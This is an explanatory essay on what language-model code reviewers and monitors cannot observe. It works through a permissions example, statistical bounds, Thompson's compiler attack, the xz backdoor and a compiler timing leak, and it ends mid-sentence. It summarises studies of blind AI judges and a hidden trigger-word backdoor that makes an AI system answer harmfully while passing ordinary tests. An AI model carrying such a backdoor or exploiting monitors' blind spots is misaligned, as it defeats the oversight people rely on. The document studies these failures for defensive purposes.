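# What language models cannot observe when they review a change

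## What does a language model see when it reviews a change?

Code review is the examination of a change to a computer system by someone other than its author, usually before the change takes effect. The proposed change can be an edit to the code, a new version of a dependency (a library that the program relies on and other people maintain), a configuration setting, or a command to run on a machine. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a programmer proposes an edit by opening a pull request, which contains a written description and a diff, the text that lists the lines the edit adds and removes. Reviewers read both, comment, and approve the edit or ask for more work.

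Many of these reviewers are now language models. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's automated reviewer, Copilot code review, does more than one in five code reviews on the site. A reviewer model is a language model that someone asks to judge whether a change is correct or safe.

Organisations give reviewer models different amounts of power. OpenAI has a model look for flaws in every pull request inside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the approvals that a pull request needs before it merges into the main code. This option was off by default when GitHub announced it in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The evidence that a model can block a merge is thin. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the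 power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) relays a headline from The New Stack, a software news site. In Claude Code, Anthropic's program in which a model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer, an automated check allows or stops each proposed action. The check has been on by default on most plans since Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

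### Code review before language models

Formal code review began at IBM. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the inspection, a meeting of about four people with fixed roles (moderator, designer, coder and tester). Each studied the material alone beforehand. In the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, talked through the design branch by branch while the others looked for errors. The moderator later checked that the author had fixed every error. Inspections were meant to save money, since Fagan estimated that early repair was 10 to 100 times cheaper than late repair. For an eight-module program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors known after six months of use. The true rate may have been lower, since this total leaves out errors that nobody had noticed by then. Fagan also advised that when code has many interfaces,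 the programmers of the code on the other side may usefully attend.

Meetings of this kind are slow, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that by the early 1990s researchers were looking for something less rigid. Most companies ended up with a lighter practice in which reviewers read diffs in a tool, each in their own time. Bacchelli and Bird examined this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, and five concerned security.

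The interviews suggest why the number was low, although a count of comments does not give the share of defects that reviewers missed. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding the change, and that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. They went outside the diff to get it, trying to run the changed code, sending emails and, in 20% to 40% of cases, talking to the author in person. Reviewers who already knew the files found subtler problems faster.

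*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a harsher view, citing a later Microsoft study which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", at least not deep ones. It argues for handing inspection over to coding agents, so a poor human record helps its case. Still, the human record is the right baseline. A person who reads only the diff lacks the same facts as a model that does, but the person can usually ask a colleague or remember what went wrong last time.

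### A two-line example

Suppose a company stores documents for its customers, and a programmer proposes this edit to a file named `permissions.py`:

```
 def check_access(user, document):
     if user.id in document.readers:
         return True
-    raise AccessDenied(user, document)
+    return False
```

The minus sign marks the line that the edit removes, and the plus sign marks the line that it adds. The other three lines are unchanged. Before the edit, the function raised an exception when a user had no right to a document. An exception is an error that halts the calling code unless that code handles it. After the edit, the function returns `False` instead. Many programmers would call this an improvement, since a function that returns yes or no is easier to work with than one that returns yes or raises an exception.

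Another file, `export.py`, contains these two lines, and the edit does not touch them:

```
 check_access(user, document)
 send_file(user, document)
```

This caller (code that uses the function) ignores the function's return value. It was safe only because the exception stopped it before it reached `send_file`. Without the exception, it continues to `send_file`, and any user can download any customer's documents.

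That leak is the effect of the change, meaning what the change does to the running system, its data and its users. The input is everything the reviewer model receives before its verdict, including whatever it fetches with tools. If the input is only the five lines of diff, the leak is a hidden effect, meaning that nothing in the input indicates it. Approving the edit would then be a false approval. A model that objects to every edit of this sort would catch the leak, but it would also raise a false alarm each time the callers turn out to be fine.

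The pull request also comes with a description. Suppose it reads, "Simplify check_access. No functional change for callers; all tests pass." This makes two claims about the change's effects. The claim about callers is false. The claim about tests may well be true, because perhaps nobody wrote a test in which a stranger tries to export a document. The model can't check either claim against the diff.

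A human reviewer who saw only the same five lines would probably approve them too. Under Fagan's advice, the author of `export.py` would have attended the review.

### Five levels of access

What a language model sees when it reviews a change depends on what its operators connect it to. Access can be divided into five levels: the diff alone; the diff with the full files it touches; a repository (all the project's files) that the model can search; the ability to run the code; and observation of the deployed system, the copy that real users depend on.

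A model given only the diff sees little of the surrounding program. By default, a diff includes three unchanged lines on either side of an edit, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *LAURA*, and earlier studies of automated review gave models only code or diffs. The change's title and description and the path of the changed file help show what the author intended, but they reveal little about callers that the author forgot. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5, given only the diff as context, made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms, as one would expect of a reviewer that has to guess at the rest of the program.

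If the model is also given the full changed files, it sees the neighbouring functions, the imports and any comments at the top. In the example, it might notice that the other functions in `permissions.py` still raise exceptions, which hints that callers expect them. Zhang and colleagues built a system that provides part of this context by extending the diff to the boundaries of the surrounding function, up to three times the diff's original length, and adding the imports. In both cases, the model does not see `export.py`, because the edit did not change it.

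A model can find code outside the change by searching for it. *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced the general availability of this ability in GitHub's Copilot, which uses tool calls to request particular files or references. The research system in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) has a separate tool for each thing a human reviewer would want to know. These tools read the whole of a changed function, locate a definition or a test, trace the callers of a changed interface, and show what the same pull request does to other files. A search for `check_access` would find the two lines in `export.py`.

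Search does not, however, reach a program in another repository that calls the same function. GitHub also excludes log files and files that list a project's dependencies from Copilot's review, so a pull request that swaps one library version for another may contain nothing that Copilot will review. Access can also differ between organisations that use the same product. If an organisation has disabled the GitHub-hosted machines on which Copilot gathers context and has not supplied its own, Copilot provides a more limited review.

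Execution means running the changed code and recording what happens. It adds facts that nobody wrote down. For example, the model can create a document, request it as a user who is not on the list of readers, and see the document arrive. It learns only about the cases it tries in the environment it has, which may be a test database with three invented customers. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 both repository access and execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They report only the combined effect, so the result does not show how much repository access and execution each contributed.

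A reviewer who can observe the deployed system also sees its live configuration, logs, data and traffic. Only then could the reviewer learn that a gateway in front of the export page already blocks outsiders, or that a forgotten nightly job calls `check_access` ten thousand times. Some products give the model some information about the deployed system. GitHub, for example, lets teams connect Copilot to issue trackers, service catalogues and incident tooling, so the model may read about last year's leak that a human colleague would remember. These sources are still reports about the system, and are only as complete and current as their writers made them.

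### Absent evidence and misread evidence

Suppose a reviewer model approves the edit to `check_access`. To know what went wrong, one has to know what was in its input.

A model given only the diff lacks the evidence to judge this edit. A second company could have the same `permissions.py`, the same edit and the same description, but with callers that all test the answer, which would make the edit harmless. The model would receive identical text from both companies, so it would have no basis for treating them differently, however well it reasoned. A more capable model might usefully flag the uncertainty, but it would still need different input, such as the callers' code, to tell which company it was dealing with.

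If `export.py` was in the input and the model approved the edit anyway, the model misread evidence it had. A better model, or the same model with more time, may read it correctly. Misreading is common enough that extra material can do harm. The benchmark *SWE-PRBench* (2026) gave models three fixed inputs: the diff with a short summary, the same input plus context about how the code executes, and all of that plus the signatures of tests. Performance fell with each addition, and the paper attributes the drop more to how the models handled the material than to which material was selected.

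A model can miss a bug because it misread the code or because it could not see the bug's effects, and a benchmark that reports only how many bugs a model missed does not separate the two. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use. They found that even a small budget was enough to catch a large share of the known severe issues, while a larger one mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. But an earlier reviewer model had already raised every issue in the test, and a human had confirmed it, so the test is informative about misreading but can reveal very little about effects that no earlier reviewer could see.

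Search complicates the distinction a little. If a model could have searched for `check_access` but didn't, its input lacks `export.py`, so the evidence was absent even though the model could have retrieved it. More reasoning over the same input will not help, but a better reasoner would probably have run the search. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes a case of this at GitHub. Engineers replaced Copilot's search tools with a set that another product already used, and in their benchmarks reviews became more expensive and caught fewer issues. The records of each run showed that the model was browsing the repository broadly when it should have been looking for answers to narrow questions. The article's example of a narrow question is close to the one above: after a change to a helper that decides whether an operation is allowed, do any callers rely on the old behaviour? New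 instructions, with the same tools, restored the quality and cut the average cost of a review by roughly 20%. What a model sees therefore depends on what it chooses to look up, within the limits of its access.

Operators also withhold evidence on purpose. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, when Anthropic first released auto mode, the check on Claude Code's actions did not receive the results of the agent's tools, so that hostile text in a file or web page could not manipulate it. Anthropic has since added particular facts to the check's input. One is the project's current status, which matters for `git reset --hard`, a command that discards any work the user has not yet saved to the project's history. The command does no damage if nothing is unsaved but can otherwise destroy a day's work, and its text is the same in both cases.

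## Can reasoning recover what the input leaves out?

A reviewer model that receives only the text of `git reset --hard` cannot work out whether any unsaved work is at stake, however long it reasons. This follows from an old result in statistics that is not specific to language models.

### Identical inputs

The two companies made the same edit to `check_access`. It leaks documents at the first company but is harmless at the second, because the function's callers differ. The reviewer model receives the same diff and description from both.

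A model's verdict depends on its input and on chance, since language models usually generate text partly at random. The random draws don't depend on the contents of `export.py`, so the model flags the edit with the same probability at both companies. If it flags 90% of harmful edits like this one, it also flags 90% of the harmless edits that give it the same input.

Training cannot supply the missing information. A model may have learned that callers often ignore return values, but it would apply that knowledge equally to both companies. Even a model that had memorised the first company's code would need something in the input to identify which company had sent the edit.

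The model could decline to answer. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) works out how much this helps. Suppose the model abstains on a fraction r of such inputs and approves or blocks the rest. Every approval is wrong at the first company, and every block is wrong at the second. The two error rates therefore add up to 1 − r, so the model avoids error at both companies only if it always abstains. At least one of the rates must be (1 − r)/2 or more. For example, a model that abstains 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time at one of the companies.

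Behera and Payal present this as a standard argument and contribute a benchmark that implements it. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, and ran every pair through 50 rounds of updates. The records available before deployment matched byte for byte in all 13,600 cases, and, as expected, each of nine decision rules gave the same decisions for both members of each pair. This confirms that the benchmark doesn't leak the answers. We can't use it to estimate how often real changes come in such pairs, because the benchmark contains nothing else.

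An input can leave out a great deal without causing this problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) states that a judge may treat two situations as one if the right verdict is the same in both. A reviewer of `check_access` needs to know what the callers do with the answer, but not what the documents are about or how many customers the company has.

A model can use reasoning to notice that the evidence is insufficient. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this by asking models to name the step that introduced the fault in records of failed agent runs. It hid fields until two runs with different true causes produced identical input, and it instructed the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. When the records still contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro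 and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. None of the five did so when the records were sparse, so irrelevant detail seems to lead models to give an answer.

Zhu and Pu also tried an instruction to rule out rival causes before answering. It lowered Claude Opus 5's rate to zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's to 13.9% and GPT-5.5's to 38.9%, and had no effect on the other two models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also abstained on more of the cases it could have answered, 34.0% compared with 24.3% before.

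### Inputs that differ a little

Exact twins are an extreme case. More often, harmful and harmless changes look somewhat different on average, so a reviewer can do better than chance. How much better depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs.

Any collection of possible inputs, such as "all diffs that touch a file with `auth` in its name", contains some share of the harmful changes and some share of the harmless ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two shares that any collection can give. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

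The limit on the reviewer follows almost at once. The inputs that a reviewer flags are themselves a collection. Its flag rate on harmful changes is the share of harmful changes in that collection, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. The difference between the two can't exceed the largest difference that any collection gives:

```
P(flag | harmful) − P(flag | harmless)  ≤  total variation distance
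```

A reviewer that decides partly at random is a mixture of reviewers that don't, so its average performance can't exceed that of the best reviewer in the mixture. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives this more general inequality for any test that returns a number between 0 and 1. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to programs that monitor AI agents, and notes that it covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records.

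Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that every diff a company's reviewer sees falls into one of three kinds.

| Kind of diff | Share of harmful changes | Share of harmless changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| Edit to shared code | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| Edit that removes a check | 20% | 5% | +15 points |

A reviewer that flags only removed checks catches 20% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a difference of 15 points. If it also flags edits to shared code, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 30%, a difference of 20 points. If it flags routine edits too, it flags every change, and the difference is zero. The largest difference, 20 points, is the total variation distance (0.20), and no reviewer that sees only the kind of diff can exceed it. Given equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes, such a reviewer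 would judge at most 60% of them correctly. This limit is (1 + 0.20)/2, from a known formula that *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) includes in an appendix.

The data processing inequality, restated in the same appendix, implies that longer reasoning cannot recover what the input leaves out. Applying any function to the data can preserve or shrink the distance between two distributions but never increase it, and a model's chain of reasoning is a function of its input, perhaps with some random draws added. Thinking harder may bring a weak reviewer much closer to the limit set by that distance, but raising the limit requires adding to the input. At the two companies, adding the callers' code would raise the distance from 0 to 1.

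### What an approval is worth

The same limit has a Bayesian form, which is easier to apply to a single change. This form uses odds, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999.

```
posterior odds  =  prior odds  ×  P(input | harmful) / P(input | harmless)
```

The prior odds are the odds of harm before anyone looks at the change. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often harmful changes produce this input than harmless ones do. The posterior odds are the odds of harm after review.

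Suppose that 1 in 1,000 changes at a company is harmful, and that harmful and harmless changes produce a certain input equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the risk is still 1 in 1,000 after the reviewer sees that input. The reviewer's approval doesn't lower the risk, even if the review was long and its reasoning sensible.

In the invented example, a routine edit has a likelihood ratio of 50/70, which lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. An edit that removes a check has a ratio of 4, which raises the risk to about 1 in 250. This is useful to know, but about 249 in 250 edits that remove a check are still harmless.

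### An experiment with exactly labelled runs

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a control experiment on a judge that can't see the fault, to find out how good such a judge can look on a common measure of performance.

The experiment concerns agents that have already acted at a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools, including ones for looking up an order, checking eligibility and issuing a refund. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility before paying, refund exactly the authorised amount, and promise nothing that the records don't support. The simulation doesn't enforce this procedure, so it will refund an order even if nobody checked its eligibility, as a real payment system would.

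Mohammadi wrote a script that always follows the procedure, and a program that inserts one fault into a correct run and replays it. Because the program knows what it changed, every label is exact and no human has to supply it. The test set has 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the final reply to the customer exactly as it was:

- looking up the order again when the policy was needed
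- requesting the policy for an invented product
- issuing a refund without the eligibility check
- refunding an amount that the check had not authorised

The other two change the reply. In one, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, and in the other it adds an invented promise.

The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model from 2024, and it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Its recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) was 34% for each of the first two faults in the list, 74% for the missing eligibility check and 76% for the wrong amount. Someone who saw only these numbers might think the judge was rather good at spotting bad refunds.

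But Mohammadi's program made each faulty run from a correct run, its clean parent, and for these four faults the judge received the same text for both. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. It was zero for all four faults. In the 151 such pairs where the judge also reviewed the parent, it gave the same verdict, stated confidence and written reasons both times.

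The recall came from the judge's tendency to flag replies that announced a refund, even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund and 10 of 17 in which the shop kept a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an order that was expired, non-refundable or another customer's. A missing eligibility check or a wrong amount could occur only where a refund was due, so those faults appeared in replies that the judge often flagged anyway. When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same judge prompts on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

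When told to check every step, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its high recall is misleading.

Mohammadi then showed the 14B model every step of the run and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +1.00. With only 100 clean runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Because both the input and the instruction had changed, he then tested them separately. Telling the model to check each step without showing it the steps left paired discrimination at about zero. Showing it the steps but asking only about the reply gave +0.69. So the model needed to see the steps, and it used them better when told to check each one.

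Even with full access, the model did not review the runs reliably. Mohammadi used four invented promises, and the model that saw every step flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs. It flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the records showed no subscription. The model judged all six steps correct and reported a clean run with 92% confidence. In this case the model had the evidence and misread it, whereas the missing eligibility check had not appeared in the reply.

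The zero would hold for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, however capable. The other figures come from one old, small model in one simulated office, and a current model might well catch the invented subscription. The exact match between replies is also artificial. When Mohammadi let the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, none of its replies matched the script's word for word. All 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had paid, so a wrong amount would have been visible. The automatic checker found faults in 13 of the 60 runs, all of them early stops, which also show in the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 runs and 18 of the 47 that passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Real faults often leave some trace in what the reviewer sees, and the request and reply may be enough to catch those that do.

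Comparing each case with its clean twin also changes how other results read. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, altered one part of a deployed AI system at a time, such as its instructions or a library, and had judges assess only the system's outputs. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the outputs from altered systems, while a simple set of rules accepted 88.6%, which the paper presents as evidence that stronger judges miss more. However, GPT-5-nano also accepted more outputs from the unaltered system (99.7% against 97.6%). The gap in acceptance rates between unaltered and altered systems was 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for a local 8B model and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it did not shrink steadily as judges got stronger.

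In another test from the same paper, Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering. It flagged 54.0% of the outputs from the unaltered system, 52.6% of those from a system with altered instructions and 51.2% of those from one with an altered library. Asking the model to be suspicious raised the number of flags but didn't help it pick out the altered systems. A program that compared a fingerprint of each component with the expected one caught every alteration in the test without any reasoning, because it had a different input. However, it missed changes to anything outside its list of components, and it flagged a harmless rewording of the instructions just as it flagged a malicious one.

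### The scope of "no functional change"

Whether a change is harmful may not have one answer. Claims such as "no functional change" are often vaguer than they look, because they can be true or false of the same code, depending on how they are interpreted.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) states the scope of any claim that two programs are equivalent. A scope has four parts. The input domain lists the inputs that count, including the system's relevant starting state. The observables are the results to compare, such as returned values, exceptions, changes to stored data, and whether the program finishes. The environment assumptions specify how libraries, files, databases and clocks behave. The resource policy sets limits, such as how long a program may run before it counts as having failed. Two programs are equivalent within a scope if, for every input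 in the domain, all the observables match under those assumptions and limits.

In one of their examples, two short programs add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a fraction. The old version does long division, and the new one uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in binary and rounds them to fit a fixed space. For 10 divided by 3, they agree on the first 15 digits. At 16 digits, the old version returns 48 and the new one returns 50, because rounding turns the last 3 into a 5. The claim "no functional change" is true for this division if nobody asks for more than 15 digits.

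The choice of what to observe matters just as much. Kachroo and colleagues describe a fix that a coding agent wrote for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The fix passed all the project's tests. On the relevant path, both the agent's fix and the official one return nothing, so they look equivalent if you compare only return values. But the official fix clears a whole cache, while the agent's clears only the part that belongs to the default database. On a site with several databases, the agent's fix could leave stale entries behind.

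The remaining two parts can decide a claim in the same way. A rewritten report may give the same totals as the old one if the server's clock is set to London time, or may count as equivalent if nobody minds that it now takes an hour. For `check_access`, the claim of no functional change for callers is true if the domain contains only users on the list of readers, because the function returns `True` for them both before and after the edit. The claim is false for everyone else, and the function exists because of those other users.

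Kachroo and colleagues require people to fix the scope of a comparison before making it, so that nobody can narrow it after finding a disagreement. Pull request descriptions rarely state a scope. A reviewer model that reads "no functional change" has to guess which inputs and results the author had in mind. It also has to guess how the deployed system uses the code, since its input may not include that information. Kachroo and colleagues' assessor bases its verdicts on predicted behaviour and can return "unclear" when such facts are missing.

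### When all the source text is visible

Even when the scope is clear and the reviewer can read every line of the program and its libraries, the reviewer faces a computational limit. The code may determine what the program does, but no general method exists for working that out.

Imagine a change that adds two lines:

```
run(P)
delete_all_documents()
```

Here P is some calculation that touches no documents. The change destroys the company's data if and only if P finishes. A reviewer that always judged such changes correctly could therefore tell, for every program P, whether it finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "finishes" and stopping if H outputs "loops", so H would be wrong about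 D in either case.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never sends a document to a stranger". No procedure can correctly decide for all programs whether they have such a property. A language model running on a computer is itself a procedure, so the theorem applies however large the model is. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent.

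Rice's theorem rules out a reviewer that always answers, is always right, and handles every possible program. It no longer applies if any one of these requirements is dropped. Many individual programs are easy to decide. For example, anyone who reads the two files can see that `export.py` leaks after the edit. Other tools don't always give an answer. A sound analyser declares a program safe only when it has a proof and otherwise abstains or rejects it, so it turns away some safe programs. Compiler developers have such a tool, Alive2. Kachroo and colleagues note that it proves that particular rewrites made by the LLVM compiler preserve a program's meaning.

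In everyday review, Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than a missing file. Most edits don't depend on hard mathematical questions, and more computation often settles the matter when the model has all the relevant text, but no amount of computation would have distinguished the two companies.

It also isn't always clear that the text is complete. A compiler translates source code in a language such as C into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes, so the result depends on the compiler as well as on the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system, used this to build an attack that no reader of source code could find. His target was `login`, the program that checks passwords.

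Thompson first altered the C compiler so that, whenever it translated `login`, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But the C compiler is written in C and translated by an older copy of itself, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. He translated this source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and restored the source to its original form. From then on, each new compiler built from the clean source contained the attack, with "no trace in source anywhere".

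Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects anyone from code they can't trust. He had constructed a pair of twins, in the sense used above. Two machines have the same source for `login` and the compiler, but one has a clean compiler binary and the other has his. A reviewer who reads every line of that source must give the same verdict for both. As elsewhere, the remedy is a different input. A later technique called diverse double-compiling rebuilds the compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated second compiler and compares the result with the suspect binary. *Ken Thompson* (wiert.me, 2016) collects links about the technique.

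### Guessing from cues

A defender of reviewer models could accept all this and reply that harmful changes rarely look exactly like harmless ones, because they tend to differ in many small ways. The change's author may have been in a hurry, the tests may be missing, or the edit may touch a function that has caused trouble before. A model trained on millions of pull requests may detect such cues better than any person, and so guess correctly about code it has never seen.

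The reply is correct but limited. The bound allows for it, because cues make the total variation distance larger than zero. If the cues are good enough, a model that sees only the diff can help human reviewers decide where to look first. But a cue gives only a probability, and the reviewer can't learn from it what `export.py` does. In the invented example, the most suspicious kind of diff carried a risk of 1 in 250.

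Cues also work only as long as the correlation behind them lasts. If careful programmers write tests and careless ones don't, tests are a good sign. Once coding agents attach tests to every edit, they may mean very little. A correlation can also hold on average and fail for a particular team. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* makes this point about software meant to detect AI-written essays. Earlier theoretical results assumed one known distribution of human writing, but students write differently from one another, and the detector has no information about how a given student writes. Harmless code changes presumably differ from team to team too.

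The more serious weakness is that an author can choose many of the cues. In the invented example, the best reviewer flags removed checks and edits to shared code. A malicious author who learns this can make every harmful change look like a routine edit. The reviewer then catches none of them and still raises false alarms on 30% of harmless changes. If the reviewer starts treating routine edits as suspicious, the author can vary the disguise until harmful changes show the same mix of edit types as harmless ones. The distance is then zero, and no reviewer with that input can do better than chance.

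Su and colleagues gave an AI system a hidden instruction that took effect only when a request contained a trigger word. On ordinary tests, which never contained the word, the altered system always made the same decisions as the original. On 58 requests with the trigger, it responded harmfully 81% of the time. They also prove that if a change has no effect on the outputs under test, collecting more of those outputs does not help detect the change.

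However, an author can't choose every cue. Anyone who wants to leak documents by editing `check_access` has to change the line that stops strangers. If a reviewer sees that line removed, that is evidence of a leak even when the tests are good and the description is friendly. It isn't proof, because the harmless edit at the second company removes the same line.

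## Which effects of a change lie outside the text?

A reviewer who has the whole repository can settle the question about `check_access` by opening `export.py`. Other effects are harder to find because the evidence is outside the source code, in a release archive, a compiler's output or a running database. It helps to sort hidden effects by where the evidence is, because that determines what a reviewer would need.

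Four incidents illustrate the main places outside the text where a change can have effects. We know a lot about them because they were serious and someone traced the cause, so we can't use them to estimate how common such effects are.

### Build and packaging

Linux users usually install a program as a package from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian that assembles a complete operating system. The distribution often builds the package from a release archive that the program's maintainers publish, and this archive can contain material that is not in the program's repository.

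This difference mattered for xz, a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that other programs use. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. The backdoor affected ssh, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and Freund thought it probably gave outsiders some form of access.

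Part of the evidence was a line in a build script, which contains the instructions for turning source code into a program. The line was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Most of the hidden code was in the repository, scrambled inside two compressed test files. A reviewer of that change would have seen two new files, whose names suggested that one was good and the other corrupt. Such files are normal in a compression project, which has to test how it handles damaged data. A diff doesn't show what is inside a compressed file.

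The repository did contain some evidence. Freund noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files, which a reviewer could have discovered by searching for their names. This evidence would have been weak, since projects accumulate unused files for innocent reasons. The hidden code later caused crashes and memory errors on some machines, and version 5.6.1 included changes that worked around them. The committer discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists, so a reviewer would have read about them as repairs to a bug.

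Debian imports the release archive, so its copy contained the extra line that was missing from the public repository. Anyone reviewing the import could have read that line, although they might not have understood it, because the script it launched was deliberately obscure.

The compression library liblzma could affect logins because of a modification that is in neither xz's repository nor OpenSSH's. OpenSSH, the usual ssh program, doesn't use liblzma directly. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to send notifications to systemd, which starts services on many Linux machines, and systemd's library depends on liblzma.

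Running the code would have helped reveal the backdoor only under certain conditions. The build added it only when producing a Debian or RPM package on 64-bit x86 Linux, so a programmer who compiled xz without packaging it got a clean library. Even on an affected machine, Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started the ssh server by hand.

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but Freund found the backdoor because ssh logins were using too much processor time and a memory checker was reporting errors. He measured a refused login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it.

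### Compilation

Thompson altered his compiler on purpose, but an ordinary compiler can also introduce a security flaw without anyone intending it.

A compiler must preserve a program's results, but it may change how long the program takes to compute them, usually to make it faster. In cryptographic code this can be dangerous, because an attacker who can time a program may be able to work out the secrets it handles. Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, in which the sequence of operations and the running time don't depend on any secret.

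PQShield, a company that makes cryptographic software, explains the technique with an example much like this one. A program has a secret bit and must store 1665 if the bit is 1, or 0 if the bit is 0. Here are two ways to write that:

```
if (bit) r = 1665; else r = 0;

r = -bit & 1665;
```

The first line branches, so the machine takes a different path for each value of the secret, and the paths may take different amounts of time. The second line uses arithmetic instead. Negating 1 gives a number whose binary digits are all ones, while negating 0 gives all zeros. The `&` operation then keeps only the digits of 1665 that line up with a one. Both lines produce the same result, but with the second, the machine performs the same steps for either value of the secret.

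The reference code for ML-KEM, a model implementation that other programmers copy or adapt, uses the second pattern. ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, is an encryption standard that lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that versions 15 to 18 of Clang, a widely used compiler, could turn the protected code back into a branch. Clang's optimiser detected that `-bit` could only be all zeros or all ones, and replaced the arithmetic with a test of the bit because its rules rated the test as faster. When PQShield compiled a careless version and a careful version of its example, the compiled central loop was the same in both.

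This single branch, in a calculation of more than 100,000 processor cycles, was enough to reveal a secret key. Purnal timed complete runs of the recipient's half of the key agreement and recovered a key for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, in about ten minutes on a laptop.

A reviewer of a pull request that added this code to a library would have read source that followed the rules. The developers of one such library, liboqs, fixed the leak in version 0.10.1, according to *CVE-2024-36405* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

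A change to the build settings could introduce the same leak without touching the library's source. Purnal found that Clang produced the branch under `-Os`, which makes programs smaller. Under `-O3`, which makes them faster, the binary contained both the branch and a safe version, and the machine appeared to use the safe one. A pull request that replaced `-O3` with `-Os` could therefore expose the key by changing one character.

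The compiled code can also depend on the target processor. In the discussion that followed Purnal's report, Michael Scott gave an example from a different cryptographic library. Clang produced a branch when it compiled a function for RISC-V processors, but not when it compiled the same function for 64-bit x86 processors. A reviewer who saw only the function would have had to give the same verdict for both. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer, replied that the function broke a traditional rule against using true-or-false values for secrets, so a reader who knew the rule could still have objected to the source.

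Timing the compiled program with different secrets, or checking its machine code for branches that depend on them, would have shown the leak.

The repair also depended on the build. Purnal and the Kyber team moved the sensitive step into a separate file, where Clang could no longer infer that the value was a single bit. Bernstein asked whether this would fail once someone turned on link-time optimisation, which lets a compiler optimise across files. He thought automated analysis of the binary was the best general defence for code that must run on many kinds of machine, but warned that the easiest tool to use might miss some paths through the program. The problem extends beyond this one function. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) ran a large-scale experiment on how compiler optimisations undo such protections.

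### Live state

Some changes have effects that depend on what a deployed system contains at the time. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites. Its own account, Cloudflare (2025), traces how this happened (times are in UTC):

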